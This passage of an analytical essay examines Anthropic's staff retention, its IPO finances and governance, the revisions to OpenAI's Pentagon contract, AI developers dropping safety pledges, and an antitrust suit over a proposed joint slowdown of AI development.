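Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With ratios of 22 and 5.7, departures would be about 7% of starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic while losing the same 21%, its ratio would have been only 8.4. Growth therefore accounts for a small part of the gap. (This is rough, since the growth rates are averages since 2022. New hires also tend to wait for their first shares before leaving, which flatters the company with more new hires.)

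One of Zeki's figures does extend past the dispute. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta was close behind Anthropic without a comparable reputation for caution. A monthly count of moves from OpenAI and Google to Anthropic, before and after February 2026, would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

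### Shares, research freedom, computing power and location

Rising share prices make it hard to tell how much employees care about the mission from the offers they turn down. For example, a researcher might turn down $10 million from Meta to keep an Anthropic package worth $4 million, including $3 million in shares. She is giving up $6 million at the current share price, but nothing if she expects the shares to triple, since her package would then be worth $10 million.

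A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits were coming for the money. Anthropic reportedly began asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy. The question is a weak filter because anyone can claim not to mind, and some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching.

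Limits on research freedom are a plausible reason for leaving DeepMind in particular. In 2025 the lab introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and a former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". SignalFire credits Anthropic's retention to researchers' autonomy, the company's unusual culture and engineers' liking for Claude, and doesn't mention safety.

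Axios reports that researchers also want computing power, but this can't explain why they left Google, which has plenty. Location can't explain moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, since both are based in San Francisco. Location may matter more in Europe, where DeepMind used to have little competition. Zeki estimates that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, as Anthropic and the French developer Mistral expanded there.

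The comparison with OpenAI is the best evidence that Anthropic had some advantage in keeping staff besides money and location. OpenAI also had fast-rising shares and interesting work, but it lost people faster. Anthropic's advantage could have come from a shared belief in safety or from better management.

### People a safety stance can drive away

Limits on military use could deter engineers who want to work on defense. No one appears to have measured this, and the effect was probably small before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon because the company allowed most military uses. After the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, these engineers had more reason to choose OpenAI or Google.

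Disappointing the people who joined for safety reasons may be a greater danger. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the risks of AI and left the industry. The company's alignment science lead, whose field is making models behave as intended, agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Coxon objected to Anthropic's continuing to develop advanced AI, so keeping the two military limits would not have satisfied him.

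Critics outside Anthropic have also urged its employees to reconsider working there. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic let early employees believe it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pushed it anyway. The post advises current and prospective employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI developer. That advice threatens recruitment more than most criticism does, because many of Anthropic's first employees came from the effective altruism and AI safety communities.

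*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees and people familiar with the company who said Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was still trying to create a race to the top on safety. The growth rate alone makes the reported struggle plausible, because if a research staff grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of the people there at the end are new (1.52 ÷ 2.52). The prospectus lists losing the company's culture as a risk to the business.

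Employees' beliefs also matter for Anthropic's governance. Under the structure in its prospectus, Anthropic gives employees a special class of stock that lets them vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. If more employees join for the money, those voting will have less reason to accept safety limits that cost the company money.

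Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and on the same day Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. Once employees can sell the shares they already own, they no longer have to stay to profit from them. The number who remain will therefore be a better measure of their attachment to the company than any evidence from the years before the listing, although some will stay for their unvested shares.

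## How commercial pressure changes the limits

A developer may change its announced limits in response to critics or competitors. OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it, following a public backlash. But between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each dropped a well-known restriction, and Google and Anthropic cited competition when they did so.

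### What OpenAI changed in March 2026

Sam Altman spent the weekend after the deal answering questions about it on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, 2026). On Monday 2 March he announced that OpenAI was adding to the agreement and said the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday (FOX 10 Phoenix, *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*). He wrote that he had wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers, but that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’*, 2026).

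Altman admitted that OpenAI had acted hastily and that its actions looked bad, but he did not admit that the first version would have allowed surveillance. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, went further, saying the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance that AI might make possible, according to TechRadar. The table compares the terms OpenAI published on 28 February with its account of the changes.

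| Subject | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance" |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The department "understands" the new ban to cover deliberate tracking with this data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | Intelligence work allowed within existing law | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
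| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy "requires human control" | No change announced |

The second row matters most. Amodei had warned that the government could lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's talks collapsed because the Pentagon still wanted to analyze such bulk data. Three days later, the Pentagon apparently accepted a limit on the same practice. It may have been more willing to compromise once it needed a replacement for Claude, or the new wording may restrict the Pentagon less than it appears to.

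Lawyers who read the new terms disagreed about how well they limited surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought they significantly strengthened the limits on surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, agreed that they were better but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". American intelligence agencies often collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners and search them later, and the government doesn't count this as intentional surveillance of Americans.

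Other phrases are just as uncertain. The ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that "tracking" and "monitoring" might only cover watching someone over time. If so, the Pentagon could still ask a model which people had visited a particular mosque and then booked a trip to New York. Carson also noted that the clause on purchased data is worded as something the Pentagon "understands", which is weaker than a direct prohibition.

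The government has interpreted ordinary words very broadly before. A surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks let the FBI demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court accepted that "relevant" covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the country.

Vague terms also weaken OpenAI's threat to terminate the contract. Tillipman noted that contractors usually can't walk away when the government breaks the terms, though OpenAI may have negotiated that right. If OpenAI terminated and a judge then accepted the Pentagon's interpretation of the terms, it might owe damages. The published wording improves on the first version, particularly on purchased data, but outsiders can't tell how binding it is without seeing the rest of the contract.

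Public pressure very probably caused the revision. On 28 February OpenAI told the public that its agreement had more guardrails than any before it, and on 2 March it was adding more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a widespread backlash and that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. It is harder to say whose pressure mattered, because people were deleting ChatGPT, employees were signing an open letter and lawyers were criticizing the published clauses in the same few days. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government.

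The revision also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, which kept the contract. The Pentagon had said all along that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, so it could accept a ban without appearing to back down. Public pressure would have faced a harder test if OpenAI had needed to choose between its users and the deal.

### Restrictions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dropped

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but still forbade using its models to develop weapons or harm others. A spokesperson said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission" and mentioned cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December, OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

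After the Project Maven protests, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge on 4 February 2025, along with one about surveillance that violates international norms. Senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead in AI.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. TIME reported that under the new version, the company would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that commitments by one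 company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The three changes aren't equally good evidence that competition loosens limits. Kaplan named rivals outright. Google's executives also wrote about competition, but mainly between countries. A company that wants defense contracts has reason to describe its interests that way. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't mention rivals, and the company may simply have wanted customers that its old policy excluded, which is a more ordinary commercial pressure.

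Anthropic softened a limit on its own conduct when it revised its policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Two days later, Amodei refused to drop the company's two limits on military use by customers.

Kaplan's reason doesn't explain the difference, because it applies to the military limits too. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon bought from someone else. One possible explanation is moral. A company can refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong even if others will do it anyway, but a pause is meant to make the world safer, and it may not do that if rivals ignore it. Another possible explanation is cost. If a pause cost Anthropic even a tenth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion at the third-quarter rate, about 17 times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year.

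### The bills Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's need for money has grown since then. On 2 November it disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion without them. Anthropic also expects $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments that the total leaves out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

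The pressure on Anthropic is clearer from when its commitments fall due than from their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, which is slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate ($16.96 billion a quarter, or about $67.8 billion a year). It projects commitments of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves about $381 billion over 39 months, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 73% just to match that, without counting staff pay.

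Customers have promised much less in return, and many can reduce their spending at short notice. Kahn reported in October that the prospectus says Anthropic "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Expensive short-term computing has already hurt its results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

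Anthropic isn't about to run out of money, though. Mowshowitz calculated in October that it had $131 billion on hand. In November, Anthropic (2026) sold 956 million shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million. The total of $81.3 billion was a record for a company going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

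This pressure gives Anthropic little reason to back down on the two military limits. In any one year, the Pentagon agreement could have paid at most 0.14% of the $70.7 billion. The pressure is much greater on any limit that would delay a new model, restrict a popular use or frighten many business customers. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan and those bills would find it very hard to stop training, whatever its leaders believed about the danger.

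### Who can overrule Anthropic's shareholders

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to drop a limit. The company's seven co-founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and issuing more stock can't dilute that vote. According to the prospectus, public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

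The founders' control has two exceptions. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among the public's votes. And the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally allows directors to accept a loss for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to accept any particular loss.

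The trustees may not be the best people to spot a dangerous compromise. The four in office in October were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Many employees own shares too, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to keep them. Voting control protects the founders from being outvoted, but they still have reason to care about the share price, and the company still has to pay for computing power.

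### The warning of "political backlash"

Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could lose it money. It warned in its prospectus that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. The prospectus doesn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

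Some of this has already happened. The company says its positions "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians, and it was still in court over the supply chain designation. It also lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls, though these may have nothing to do with its views on safety.

Anthropic says it expects to continue its political advocacy anyway. The warning makes that easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the risk. The warning evidently didn't put many investors off. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later, it and its existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83.

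### Whether safety talk is marketing

Critics of Anthropic argue that its warnings about AI are good for business. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes its positions on safety and regulation as part of its brand, and contrasts its opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its support for a much weaker one. (This is a little unfair. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.)

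Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Such warnings can also serve as advertising, since a product that might endanger humanity must be very powerful. A slowdown that froze developers in their current positions would also benefit the leader most.

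If talk of danger were mainly a sales pitch, a document for investors might be expected to emphasize it. Accounts differ on whether the prospectus did. Nolan highlighted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic's safety statements closely, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Either way, a prospectus's wording is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

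When critics say Anthropic cares only about its image, the usual reply is that it has turned down money, which a company with that motive would avoid doing. The strength of this argument depends on how much each decision seemed likely to cost when Anthropic made it, since some cost nothing until circumstances changed.

| Act | What the developer stood to lose at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
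| Anthropic's pledge to pause training, 2023 | Little, unless its safeguards fell behind | Competition made a pause far more expensive, and Anthropic dropped the pledge |
| Anthropic's two military limits, as first adopted | Almost nothing, since officials accepted them | The Pentagon demanded their removal |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, September 2025 | Several hundred million dollars, by Amodei's estimate | The ban may also have protected its models from copying |
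| Anthropic's refusal to drop the two limits, February 2026 | Up to $100 million a year, plus the effects of a designation | A court blocked most of the punishment, and revenue grew |
| OpenAI's red lines, February 2026 | Nothing obvious, since it announced them with the contract | A backlash led it to add terms |
| Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, September 2026 | Little, unless rivals joined in | Subscribers sued |

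The first two rows look like sacrifices only in hindsight. Anthropic gave up nothing when it wrote the military limits, so the real evidence is its decision to keep them when threatened. The refusal was a real risk at the time, though Claude's later rise in the app charts can make it look like clever marketing.

Refusing to sign just to keep staff would have been a strange gamble when the company's whole customer base was under threat, but it is possible. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its principles, and some might have left if it had signed, so even a chief executive with no principles might have refused.

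The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about those two limits, or employed people who did. It is much weaker evidence of how they would act if safety required them to delay a model. Sincerity also doesn't rule out marketing, because a company can profit from warnings it believes.

### Joint limits and the antitrust suit

If all the developers adopted the same limit, none of them would lose business to a less restrictive rival. But the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had an 80% chance of refusing a particular use (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance that all four refused would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An agreement would raise that chance, but only if everyone kept to it and no outsider offered a good enough model.

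In February, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer. Common terms would stop developers from undercutting one another, but these included the lawful-purposes clause that Anthropic had refused, so Anthropic would have had to loosen its limits to accept them.

In July, AI workers and executives signed a statement on slowing AI development. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Amodei asked the US government to mediate the developers' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for a waiver. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed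 that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

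The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, and public replies to an essay are thin evidence of one, because several executives can endorse the same idea without promising one another anything. If the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A joint refusal to supply the Pentagon could also be risky. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers who had together refused to take court-appointed cases until the city of Washington paid them more, although the AI developers, unlike those lawyers, are not seeking higher fees.

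Some critics think developers are exaggerating the legal obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks without one. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts the industry should be allowed to police itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies legally allowed to agree to slow down could also use their meetings to protect their profits.

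Anthropic holds that AI developers must do most of the slowing down together. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus indicates that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will not slow its development alone. This follows the reasoning Kaplan gave in February, and it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on competitors that have strong reasons to hesitate.

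A law would avoid both problems, because it would bind every developer and wouldn't require rivals to agree. Congress could, for example, bar the government from using AI to assemble purchased data into profiles of Americans, and then no supplier could win a contract by allowing it. The prospects for broader rules looked poor in September. Trump rejected calls for regulation and said strong rules would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.
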